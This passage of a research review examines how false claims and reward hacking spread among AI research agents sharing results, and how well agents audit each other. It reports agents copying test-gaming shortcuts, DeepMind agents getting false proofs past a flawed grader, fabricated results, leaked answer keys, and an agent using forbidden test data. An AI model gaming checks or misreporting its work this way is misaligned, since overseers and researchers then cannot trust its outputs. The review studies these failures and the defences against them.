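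A false passage about the question lowered a lone agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages usually did little harm. Becker and colleagues tested whether discussion helped by comparing each debate with a majority vote among three agents that had read the same passages but did not talk to each other. When one of the three had read the false passage, debating was never significantly better than voting. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded peers who would have outvoted it. When two or all three had read the false passage, debating was usually better, by up to 24 points.

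The misinformed agents were no more persuasive than other agents that disagreed with the group. They did more damage because they disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. The others adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when all three agents had read the passage and then voted. The debates used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less harm.

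Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false statement through six widely used systems for coordinating agents. In one set of tests, they put an outdated but plausible notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six systems, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where some agents were reviewers.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two systems, a central agent coordinates all the others. An error that started with this agent reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary member reached only 10% of the agents in one system and 16% in the other. A widely read paper in a shared store, or the champion program in AutoScientists, is similarly central.

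Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for when an error starts to grow:

β × ρ > δ

β is the chance that an agent relying on the error passes it on to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. ρ measures how densely the agents are connected, and equals six if every agent reads six others. If agents drop an error 10% of the time, then in such a group it grows even when only 2% of exposures succeed, since 0.02 × 6 = 0.12. In the tests, β was between 37% and 92% and δ was at most 2.5%, so agents adopted the error readily and almost never gave it up. The condition applies to agents that read each other repeatedly. In a one-way chain ρ is zero, but an error can still reach the end.

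In another set of tests, the researchers inserted a false claim into the agents' messages during data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. A plain false claim rarely reached the final result, although in one system it did in 47% of the mathematics tasks. When the same kind of claim appeared to come from company policy or an urgent security notice, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of tasks in five of the systems. An accepted paper in a shared store also carries some authority, so agents may treat it more like these official-looking claims than like plain ones.

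Xie and colleagues built a defence layer that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims already confirmed, and returns contradicted ones to the sender. When agents only reviewed their own messages, 32% of the final results were free of the planted claim. With the layer, the figure was 89% in the setting that used the least text and 94% in the strictest. The first used about 1.7 times as much text per clean result as self-review, and the second 4.5 times as much. Blocking false claims was essential. A version that only detected them kept 3% of results clean, compared with 2% without any defence.

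These success rates would probably be lower in research. The layer could check claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built, but none exists for a new finding. The layer would therefore have to mark most new findings as uncertain, and in the setting that uses the fewest resources, it labels uncertain claims and forwards them.

A shared memory can also make existing falsehoods look better supported without adding new ones. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared agents that could read their shared memory with agents that could not. In 60 test cases with one family of models, reading the memory raised the number of statements per case from 2.2 to 8.3, but the number of false entries barely changed (28 with reading, 27 without). According to the study, reading led agents to express agreement with falsehoods they had already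 received from outside. An agent that counts supporting statements could mistake this agreement for independent evidence, as readers did with the citations that Greenberg mapped.

### Shortcuts that a check has accepted

Agents can also copy reward hacking, which means getting work accepted without doing it properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before the results were known.

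Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or take a forbidden shortcut to pass. Most agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, and 7% of them took the shortcut when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted shortcut, 94% took one themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work.

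This contrast probably overstates the effect of seeing a shortcut. The records apparently came from teammates working on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt others. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted shortcuts each agent saw:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
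| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The effect is still large, but GPT-5.6-luna often took the shortcut without having seen one. This seems to be because agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 44% of lone agents who were told this took the shortcut, compared with 6% of team agents who were not.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted shortcut in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. This may not hold for every Claude model or task. Vaid cites *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5.

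Rejecting a shortcut did not stop agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the shortcut's acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, the share of agents that took the shortcut fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 shortcuts, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them took a shortcut. It is unclear how much of that 34% was due to seeing the rejected work, because between 6% and 44% of agents took a shortcut without seeing any example, depending on their instructions.

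Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the labels mattered. Or they may learn a method that works, which would explain why many also copied rejected shortcuts. If the second reason matters, a store that keeps failed work visible for openness could spread bad methods.

A warning from an honest teammate helped most when the system had not yet accepted the shortcut. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled shortcut, but 82% copied an accepted one.

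Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent took the shortcut in every round. On one problem, the share of agents taking it rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when no one posted warnings. On a second problem, with the same model, none of the 3,055 submissions used it.

Copied shortcuts are also a problem for the mathematical models of checking, which assume that every new claim is equally likely to introduce an error of its own. In Vaid's experiments, a single bad example could raise that likelihood from 9% to 86%. A copied shortcut doesn't rely on the first agent's result, so it isn't an inherited error in the usual sense. If a store withdrew the first shortcut and everything that depended on it, the copies would remain.

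### False proofs in a shared library

Google DeepMind described a similar case in mathematical research in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 formally stated conjectures. When a grading program accepted a proof, the system automatically added it to a shared library.

The agents had solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the grading program. Within 27 minutes, the program had accepted false proofs for the other 34. Agents looking through the library for useful techniques found the false proofs and copied the approach. 14% of the agents took part, including 5% that had at first refused. About 24% objected, and 62% never noticed.

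The design gave agents reasons to join in the cheating. Each problem went permanently to whichever agent submitted first, so honest agents were running out of problems to solve. The researchers had threatened to reject any attempt to cheat, but only the grading program enforced this. Some agents complained to the organisers through a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run.

The open library also helped agents discover the fraud. One agent examined the accepted proofs, worked out what had happened and warned three others. The Next Web reports that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed this audit. The first false proof does seem likely to have happened anyway, because one agent found it by itself. But without the library, each of the other agents would have had to find the flaw on its own, so fewer would probably have exploited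 it.

### What agents gain by sharing

Stopping agents from sharing would also give up progress. In the main AgentRxiv experiment, access to earlier agent papers raised the best mathematics score from about 74% to 78%. Schmidgall and Moor ran the version with access three more times and averaged 77.4%, so the gain was probably not luck. Three laboratories sharing papers reached 76.2% after seven papers, whereas a single laboratory needed 23. Running three laboratories cost about $280 instead of $92, because each wrote as many papers as the single laboratory.

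The best of 40 scores on the same 500 problems is probably partly due to luck, so results on other tests are better evidence that the gain was real. With the same small model, the best method from the single laboratory raised accuracy from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions and from 63.1% to 70.8% on a broad reasoning test. The gain on graduate-level science questions was only 2.5 points, and Schmidgall and Moor found that average accuracy on these questions across five models fell slightly.

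The laboratories made this progress even though some papers in the store contained invented results. A likely reason is that they used earlier papers mostly for ideas and then tested their own versions. A false paper might lead a laboratory to waste an experiment on a bad method, but it would not make the next method's measured accuracy wrong. The risk is greater when an agent uses an earlier result without testing it, as agents B, C and D did with the learning rate.

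*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) provides newer evidence, though from only three runs with sharing and three without. Two agents searching for better training programs progressed faster and reached a higher average score when they could see each other's results. In the runs without sharing, some programs changed how performance was measured, and the researchers found these programs by hand and excluded them. Isolation therefore doesn't prevent agents from taking shortcuts, although it may stop other agents from copying them.

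### How earlier papers steer later research

A shared finding can influence what agents study next as well as what they believe. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a population of about ten thousand research agents organised into laboratories. A few hundred lead agents compete for computing time by writing proposals, which a panel of AI judges ranks. A human issues the calls for proposals but does not assign work.

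The first direction was to improve the initial training of language models. The laboratories proposed to study growth, which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One early paper reported a small gain but left open whether to count the training of the small model. The human wrote each later call in response to such papers, so the calls became narrower and work converged on growth.

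This can be efficient if the early papers are right. But if the first gain had come from an error, the population could have spent much of its budget investigating it, much as researchers did with candidate genes for depression. Asaria and colleagues cite research showing that communities that share every result immediately tend to converge early, sometimes on a wrong answer. In their design, laboratories therefore present results at periodic conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which one is ahead.

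A later project shows how a laboratory can build on a paper without inheriting its errors. A laboratory uninvolved in the early work rebuilt the whole training process and counted the computation used for the small model. Its ordinary model, trained from scratch, scored quite differently from the one in the earlier paper because the laboratory had prepared the training text again. It therefore compared the grown model with its own baseline rather than the published one. Reusing the published baseline to save computing time could have made the comparison badly misleading.

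The laboratory reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computation, more than twice the advantage reported in the earlier paper. Other laboratories that tested the claim did not all agree. The human has since opened a call to settle the matter. No one outside the project has reviewed the papers.

Errors also spread between laboratories without appearing in a paper first. One agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. The library of papers would not have shown where those results came from.

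### From short tasks to long research programmes

Vaid's programming tasks are good evidence of how agents react when a shared record shows that a shortcut worked. The DeepMind case suggests that the same thing can happen in harder research when a program decides what to accept. But Vaid's exact rates probably don't apply to research, because honest code could never pass Vaid's faulty test, whereas a research agent can often report a negative result and still have it accepted. Vaid's agents also saw complete working code, which is easier to copy than a misleading experiment described in a paper.

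It is also uncertain whether bad habits would last through a long programme. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted shortcut on the first problem, 70% took one on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Systems that replace their agents regularly, as the Station does, may therefore lose some bad habits. They would lose fewer if agents wrote shortcuts down for later use, as some did in the DeepMind case.

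False findings may last longer than habits, because a store is designed to preserve findings. A long programme gives agents more chances to discover a mistake, but also more time to build on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, discusses two systems that accumulate findings over a research programme, one of them for a month. Neither system's developers tested whether the programme would recover if a stored finding proved wrong. They could test this by planting a false finding in a copy of the store, then counting how many later claims rely on it and measuring how long the agents take to notice.

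## Can agents catch each other's errors?

Agents catch many of each other's errors when they can run the code or trace numbers through the record of an experiment. They do much worse when they only read the paper, and they often fail to notice that a conclusion does not follow from correct results.

A checker can be judged by its recall, the share of real errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its objections that are right. In the simple checking model described earlier, checkers with a recall of at least 86% are sure to eliminate an error if they check every new claim in the store deeply enough. Precision matters too, because a checker that objects to everything has perfect recall but would remove every claim from the store, including the correct ones.

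### A community of 936 agents

The largest trial of agents checking each other ended in November 2026. Its leaders were Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a company that runs a site for discussing papers. Maier gives the fullest account. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms and produced 936 studies. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small open-weight language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

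Reports differ on how much of the raw data is public. Maier writes that the full archive includes data, manuscripts, code, reviews and chat logs. *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science (Torres, 2026), lists papers, code, reviews and chat logs but not data.

Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected their own claims before the paper came out, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing the claim. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often. This is healthier than the situation Nissen and colleagues modelled, in which researchers publish few of their negative results.

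Agents also audited headline findings by recalculating them from saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the numbers in those claims were not invented or mistyped, but recalculating a result cannot show whether the experiment itself was faulty.

Agents did find faulty experiments at the Journal of Agent Research, which one laboratory founded in the final week. Its referees were also agents, and their 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, less than four cents each. When credit ran out and the referees had to stop, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was meant to discover, and one script replaced wrong answers with right ones. The editor issued a warning, and less than two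 minutes later another agent checked its own paper, found that answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

The trial provides less evidence about long chains of dependent results. According to Maier, citation chains in the community were no deeper than chance would predict, so there is little sign that agents extended each other's findings step by step. Errors may have had few opportunities to accumulate.

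Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. According to Maier, however, this advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replications. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human preprints. Two Gemini models judged the papers from their text alone. In a separate test in the same study, all 21 text-only judges failed a basic sanity check that used papers with scrambled words.

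### Reading the paper or running the code

The journal's referees also read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. If half the drafts in a queue were broken, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that a draft was broken from 50% to only 52%.

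A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees found many real problems but could not tell which ones would overturn the conclusion. Withdrawing a headline claim from a store after every major criticism would have been a mistake about half the time.

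*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found similar weaknesses outside this community. Models acting as reviewers missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. When the researchers supplied the figures, the scores rose slightly and the models found fewer errors.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how much tools help AI reviewers find errors. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to reversed conclusions. The table shows the share of errors that several reviewers found in the astrophysics papers. The first four rows use Claude Opus 4.7, either in a single call without tools or in Claude Code, an agent that can run programs. The last row is Skepthical, the team's own system, which combines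 models from three companies.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, one-sentence prompt | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% |
| Single call, detailed instructions | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |

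Claude Code could write scripts and download the cited papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than a single call did. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found more of the numerical and mathematical errors. It never downloaded the cited papers. Skepthical, which always retrieves them, found far more of the citation errors. A store that wants agents to use their tools should therefore require them to.

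The tools made no significant difference on the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer calculations and cite work that the models seem to know better. The best reviewer on those papers was a single GPT-5.5 call with detailed instructions, which found 81% of all errors. Skepthical did best on the astrophysics papers with 71%, so both top scores are below 86%.

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the reviewers unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, an automated panel judged fewer than 10% of the objections to be clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of those objections were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers.

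### Audits with a full record

An auditor can do better if it sees how the work was done. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a research system that records every action, so that an auditing agent can trace a claim to the analysis behind it. To test this, they took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor, running on GPT-5.6-Sol, had to identify the altered claims. Queen and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall:

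F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with the full record, but only 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the report alone was almost useless for this task.

The auditor did less well with the records of two other research systems, partly because the evidence was harder to find. In one case, the altered report gave a dataset's coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only 3 of 6 audits caught this, because the true figure was in a separate file that the relevant summary only referenced. In another, the altered report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission. A missing warning is harder to catch than a wrong number because the report contains nothing for the auditor to look up.

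In one very small test, auditing agents also helped people find errors. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors planted in a paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found 0.25 errors each on average, while the four who also had an auditing agent and the full record found 3.5.

Queen and colleagues caution that these tests measure whether auditors can find errors in a record, not whether the science is correct. Still, the auditors found some errors that nobody had planted. In one run, the research agent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. An auditing agent identified the round in which this happened, and the team resumed from an earlier checkpoint with stricter controls.

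### Recall rose to 99% in eighteen months

The highest recall comes from CRED, a benchmark for papers that evaluate public policies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote a codebook of the errors that such papers can contain, then tested 80 combinations of models and settings on papers with one known error each. They also tested some of these combinations on papers with two errors. Recall rose from around 30% to 99%. In February 2026, the best models still missed one error in six, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July. Over the past year, the lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90.

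There is no matching precision figure for the 99%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether a checker's objections were valid, but that checker was an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they selected it. They also found that recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and that the checkers' stated confidence is too unreliable to use in deciding when a person can skip the review.

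Several errors per paper may be normal. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an automated checker on 1,000 policy papers written by AI. The checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. False alarms probably do not explain most of those 842. Even if the checker caught nearly all the papers with severe errors and wrongly flagged half of the papers without them, about 70% of the papers would still contain a severe error.

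The same report describes a check of 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals. Several AI models and a human reviewer found a grave error in about 10% of them. The two checks used different methods, so the 84% and 10% figures are only roughly comparable.

### Planted errors are easier to find than real ones

To measure recall, researchers need to know where the errors are, and the simplest way to ensure that is to plant them. But a planted error usually conflicts with something left unchanged elsewhere. If someone changes an accuracy in the abstract from 84% to 94%, the table still shows 84%, and a checker only has to notice the conflict. A real mistake may create no such conflict. Agent D's inflated score, for example, would be the same in the abstract, the tables and the logs, because the leaked test data affected the experiment itself.

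The people who plant errors also decide which kinds to include. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may not match naturally occurring errors, and CRED measures only errors that fit its codebook. Nobody knows the true percentages, but suppose 70% of real errors fit the codebook and a checker finds 99% of those but only 30% of the rest. Its overall recall is then 78%, which is too low for the guarantee in the simple model.

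Agents can also adapt to a checker. If an agent runs a checker on its own draft and fixes every error the checker finds, only the errors it misses remain. Running the same checker again before the draft enters the store would then catch very little, whatever the checker's recall on a benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies in which automated checkers helped train language models, similarly found that a checker's mistakes changed as the model improved. Its accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to its reliability during training. The most harmful mistakes were the ones the model could find and exploit.

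Tests on real errors have given lower detection rates. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with eight attempts per paper, the checkers missed roughly 40% of these errors. They also reported several problems per paper that matched no known error, though some of those may have been real. An earlier benchmark, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), collected 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and the best model found only about 21%. Checkers have improved greatly since that test. Both results predate the model that reached 99% on CRED, so the gap between planted and real errors may be smaller than these figures suggest.

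Agents can find real errors with few false alarms, at least when they compare a paper with its code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent examine 100 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. It found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code available, and backed about half of them with checks that anyone can run. After a second agent had tried to refute each finding, eleven researchers evaluated 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. It is unknown how many discrepancies the agents missed, because nobody has a complete list.

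### When checkers miss the same errors

A second checker is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each checker misses a share m of errors, the share that both miss is:

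m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

For m = 10%, a correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8% and a correlation of 0.39 gives 4.5%.

Correlations of this size are typical of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

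Kohli used a standard formula to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the correlation between judges is ρ, a panel of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

Most of Kohli's models are now old, but newer panels have the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human majority on 38 items in one of three tests. If the models erred independently, we would again expect fewer than one such item. Some items are hard for every model, which could explain part of this overlap, but an error that every checker misses still gets into a shared store.

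Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Variety helped somewhat, since two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families when they estimated rough quantities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model.

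These panels judged short texts or answered simple questions, but research papers offer more ways to check a claim. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical missed 9 of the 45 numerical errors and Claude Code with detailed instructions missed 4. The correlation between their misses was about 0.04, which implies that they both missed only one error. The correlation was equally low for citation errors, but each reviewer missed so many of these that both missed 18 of the 45.

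Combining a language model with an ordinary program is another way to avoid shared blind spots. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check whether numbers in agent-written papers came from the right source. It certified 102 numbers, 11 of them wrongly. When certification also required a match from their label-matching program, 52 numbers passed, one of them wrongly, but 40 properly supported numbers lost their certification.

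Some shared errors come from assumptions that all the agents accept. Torres describes a competitor in a protein-design contest who made one agent a reviewer. The reviewer helped, but it shared assumptions with the agents it reviewed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a method for using agents in economic theory, warns that a flawed step in a proof would go unnoticed if both the agent that proposes the proof and the agent that checks it accept the step. A simulation that confirms a claim with only one random seed could also mislead both agents, much as agent A's single lucky run did.

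### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

Current agents are good at finding invented numbers, misattributed results and code that differs from its description, if they have the code and a well-organised record and use both. They are less reliable at finding omissions, such as the missing warning about reused data, and worst at judging what a correct result means.

In the community of 936 agents, 552 abstracts reported null results, meaning a test found no statistically significant effect. According to Maier, 68% of these abstracts treated the null result as proof that no effect existed, which is a mistake because a small study can easily miss a real effect. In a shared store, such a claim would have the same effect as wrongly listing a good idea as a dead end. Checking the numbers would not reveal the error because the numbers are correct.

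The journal's referees objected to exaggerated claims in about three quarters of the submissions. But they objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to broken ones, so it is unclear how many objections were justified. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on how often they could call a model, and interpreted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Each data point could be traced to an output file, but the files recorded failed requests.

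Agents seem to catch errors better once someone has raised a specific suspicion. According to the report that Cowen quotes, the economist Alexis Akira Toda found in work on economic theory papers that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace the human judgment that locates it. In one of the DiscoveryAgent projects, the system treated genes as evolutionary relatives because their names began with the same letters, such as CD. The analysis ran without trouble, but a later audit found that the grouping made no biological sense and had compromised the conclusion of an entire round. Queen and colleagues conclude that experts still need to check such assumptions themselves.

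## How can a store record what each result rests on?

In the DiscoveryAgent tests, an auditor with the full record of the work identified altered claims far more reliably than one with only the report. Such a record is usually called provenance, and it covers the data, code, runs and earlier claims that an agent used to make a claim. Software can capture most of this automatically. The main exception is which earlier claims a result depends on, which someone has to judge because no log contains it.

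### A complete entry

Agent B, from the learning-rate example, compared two network designs at the rate of 0.003 that A had recommended. A useful entry for B's claim might look like this, with invented numbers:

```
Claim B-1     With a well-chosen learning rate, design 1 scores
              higher than design 2 on the test images.
Refuted if    Design 2 scores at least as high when each design
              has its best learning rate, averaged over ten seeds.
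Numbers       84.1% (design 1): mean of runs 1-5, column "test",
              file results.csv
              82.6% (design 2): mean of runs 6-10, same column
Runs          12 started, 10 finished, 2 crashed (11 and 12).
              Seeds 1-5 for each design. Learning rate 0.003.
Code          compare.py, version 7, with the command that runs it
Data          Image set, version 2, with lists of training and
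              test files
Fingerprints  results.csv 5e1f, compare.py 90ab, image set c47d
Needs         A-1, version 1: "0.003 is the best learning rate."
Also read     F-2 (suggested these designs), G-5
Checks        Agent E, reproduction: same numbers. Checking depth
              0, so E did not examine A-1.
Written by    Software: runs, code, data, fingerprints, sources read
              Agent B (model and version): all else except checks
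```

The entry covers one claim rather than a whole paper. The narrower claim that design 1 scores higher at a learning rate of 0.003 would get its own entry, with an empty needs line.

A store can record each number with the file, column, set of runs and calculation it came from. This matters because the typical error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found was a real number attached to the wrong experiment. They could trace those numbers because the benchmark had released the agents' complete working directories.

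A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, so it changes when the file does. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) describe a materials laboratory where someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but rereading the stored file gave 8.97. The notebook did not record which version of the reading program had produced the value, and 62% of its files had no fingerprint. Nobody could therefore tell from the database whether the file had changed, the program had changed, or the researcher had picked a different measurement.

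The entry includes the crashed runs so that readers can see whether B left anything out. The checks line gives the method and depth because "verified" alone could mean that E had only rerun the code.

The needs line must also distinguish "and" from "or". If agent H had independently found that 0.003 is best, the line should read "A-1 or H-3", since either claim alone would be enough to support B-1. A plain list of both would not show whether B-1 is still supported when one of them fails.

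### Reading a source is not the same as needing it

B read three earlier claims but needs only one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, define nine relations between the items in an agent's record and give a test for each. Their tests help to separate four relations that people often confuse:

| Relation | Test | Sources in B's case |
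|---|---|---|
| B read the source | Look in the log for what the software gave B | A-1, F-2, G-5 |
| B cited it | Look at what B wrote | A-1, G-5 |
| It influenced B | Remove it, rerun B and see whether B acts differently | A-1, F-2 |
| B's claim needs it | Remove it and ask whether the claim is still warranted | A-1 |

F-2 influenced B by suggesting which designs to compare. B's comparison would be just as good if F-2 turned out to be wrong. The survey calls influence "depend-on", but dependency means something different here.

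Of the relations in the survey, "support" is the closest to need. A source supports a claim if accepting the source justifies the claim to a standard set in advance. Anyone can judge this by reading the source and the claim, without knowing what the agent did. But a claim may have enough support from other sources, so the store also has to record whether the claim would still meet the standard without this one.

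Confusing these relations causes different mistakes. If a store treated everything B had read as a dependency, it would flag B-1 whenever G-5 failed. If it relied on citations, it would miss cases like the papers that used the retracted omega-3 trial without citing it, and it would accept citations to sources that do not support the claim. An agent may also garble a claim it takes from a real passage, so that the claim has a source but no support.

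The tests also differ in reliability. A log shows reliably what B read. Testing influence takes a rerun, and probably several, because a language model may act differently each time even with the same input. Need is a matter of judgment, and two judges may disagree. Wang and colleagues therefore label each link as logged by the software, inferred later by someone, or declared by the agent. They consider declared links the weakest. B's needs line is only a declaration until someone else has examined it.

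### From web standards to agent-native packages

The main standard for provenance is W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It describes things, activities and those responsible for them, with links such as "used" and "was derived from". A program can follow these links from a chart back to the run and data behind it. But Wang and colleagues point out that PROV has no link for "supports". Nanopublications, a format from 2010, each contain a single claim and its provenance, but no code to run.

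According to Ding and colleagues, the "Robot Scientist" systems that studied yeast genes in the 2000s logged their hypotheses and provenance in a form that programs could read. Most language-model agents do not keep such records. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports that current research agents, including the AI Scientist, do not implement PROV.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing papers with an "agent-native research artifact", a folder that agents can search and run. The folder contains the scientific argument, the code with its settings, a tree of everything the researchers tried, and the raw results. Each claim has a status, a condition that would refute it, a pointer to its evidence, and a list of the claims it depends on.

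Agents given these packages correctly answered 93.7% of 450 questions about research projects, compared with 72.4% for agents given a conventional paper and code. Much of the gain came from extra information, because Liu and colleagues built the packages partly from expert checklists and logs of failed runs that the other agents did not have. On questions that a published paper alone could answer, the gap was only 7 points (96.7% against 89.8%). Success at reproducing experiments rose from 57.4% to 64.4%, again with help from the checklists. One agent with a package and two with conventional materials fabricated results.

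In another test, the tree of failed attempts gave agents an early lead on all five open-ended tasks. But on two of them, the agent without the tree finished ahead by pursuing approaches the tree did not suggest.

A short program could find every broken link between claims and experiments in such a package. Liu and colleagues planted 115 defects, and an auditing agent found 83% of them. It caught all 23 claims that cited a nonexistent experiment, but only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim. Numbers should also come directly from files. The article gives the size of its own tree as 114 entries in one place and 94 in another, presumably because the tree grew after someone had written part of the text.

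*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that maps an agent's work without altering it. The software copies the session transcript unchanged, and a second agent then groups the events into steps and connects them with six types of link, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In a test on air-quality data, a reviewer could trace the reported daily pattern through the links to the plot, the script, the script's failed first run and the repair.

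The transcript is reliable, but the links are the second agent's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that these links may be incomplete or wrong. They demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions and did not measure whether reviewers find more errors with it. Each graph covers a single session, so a store would still have to connect B's claim to A's.

*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) packages a whole working session without turning it into an argument. It also cites F(AI)2R, a format that marks whether each contribution came from a person or an AI and whether anyone has verified it.

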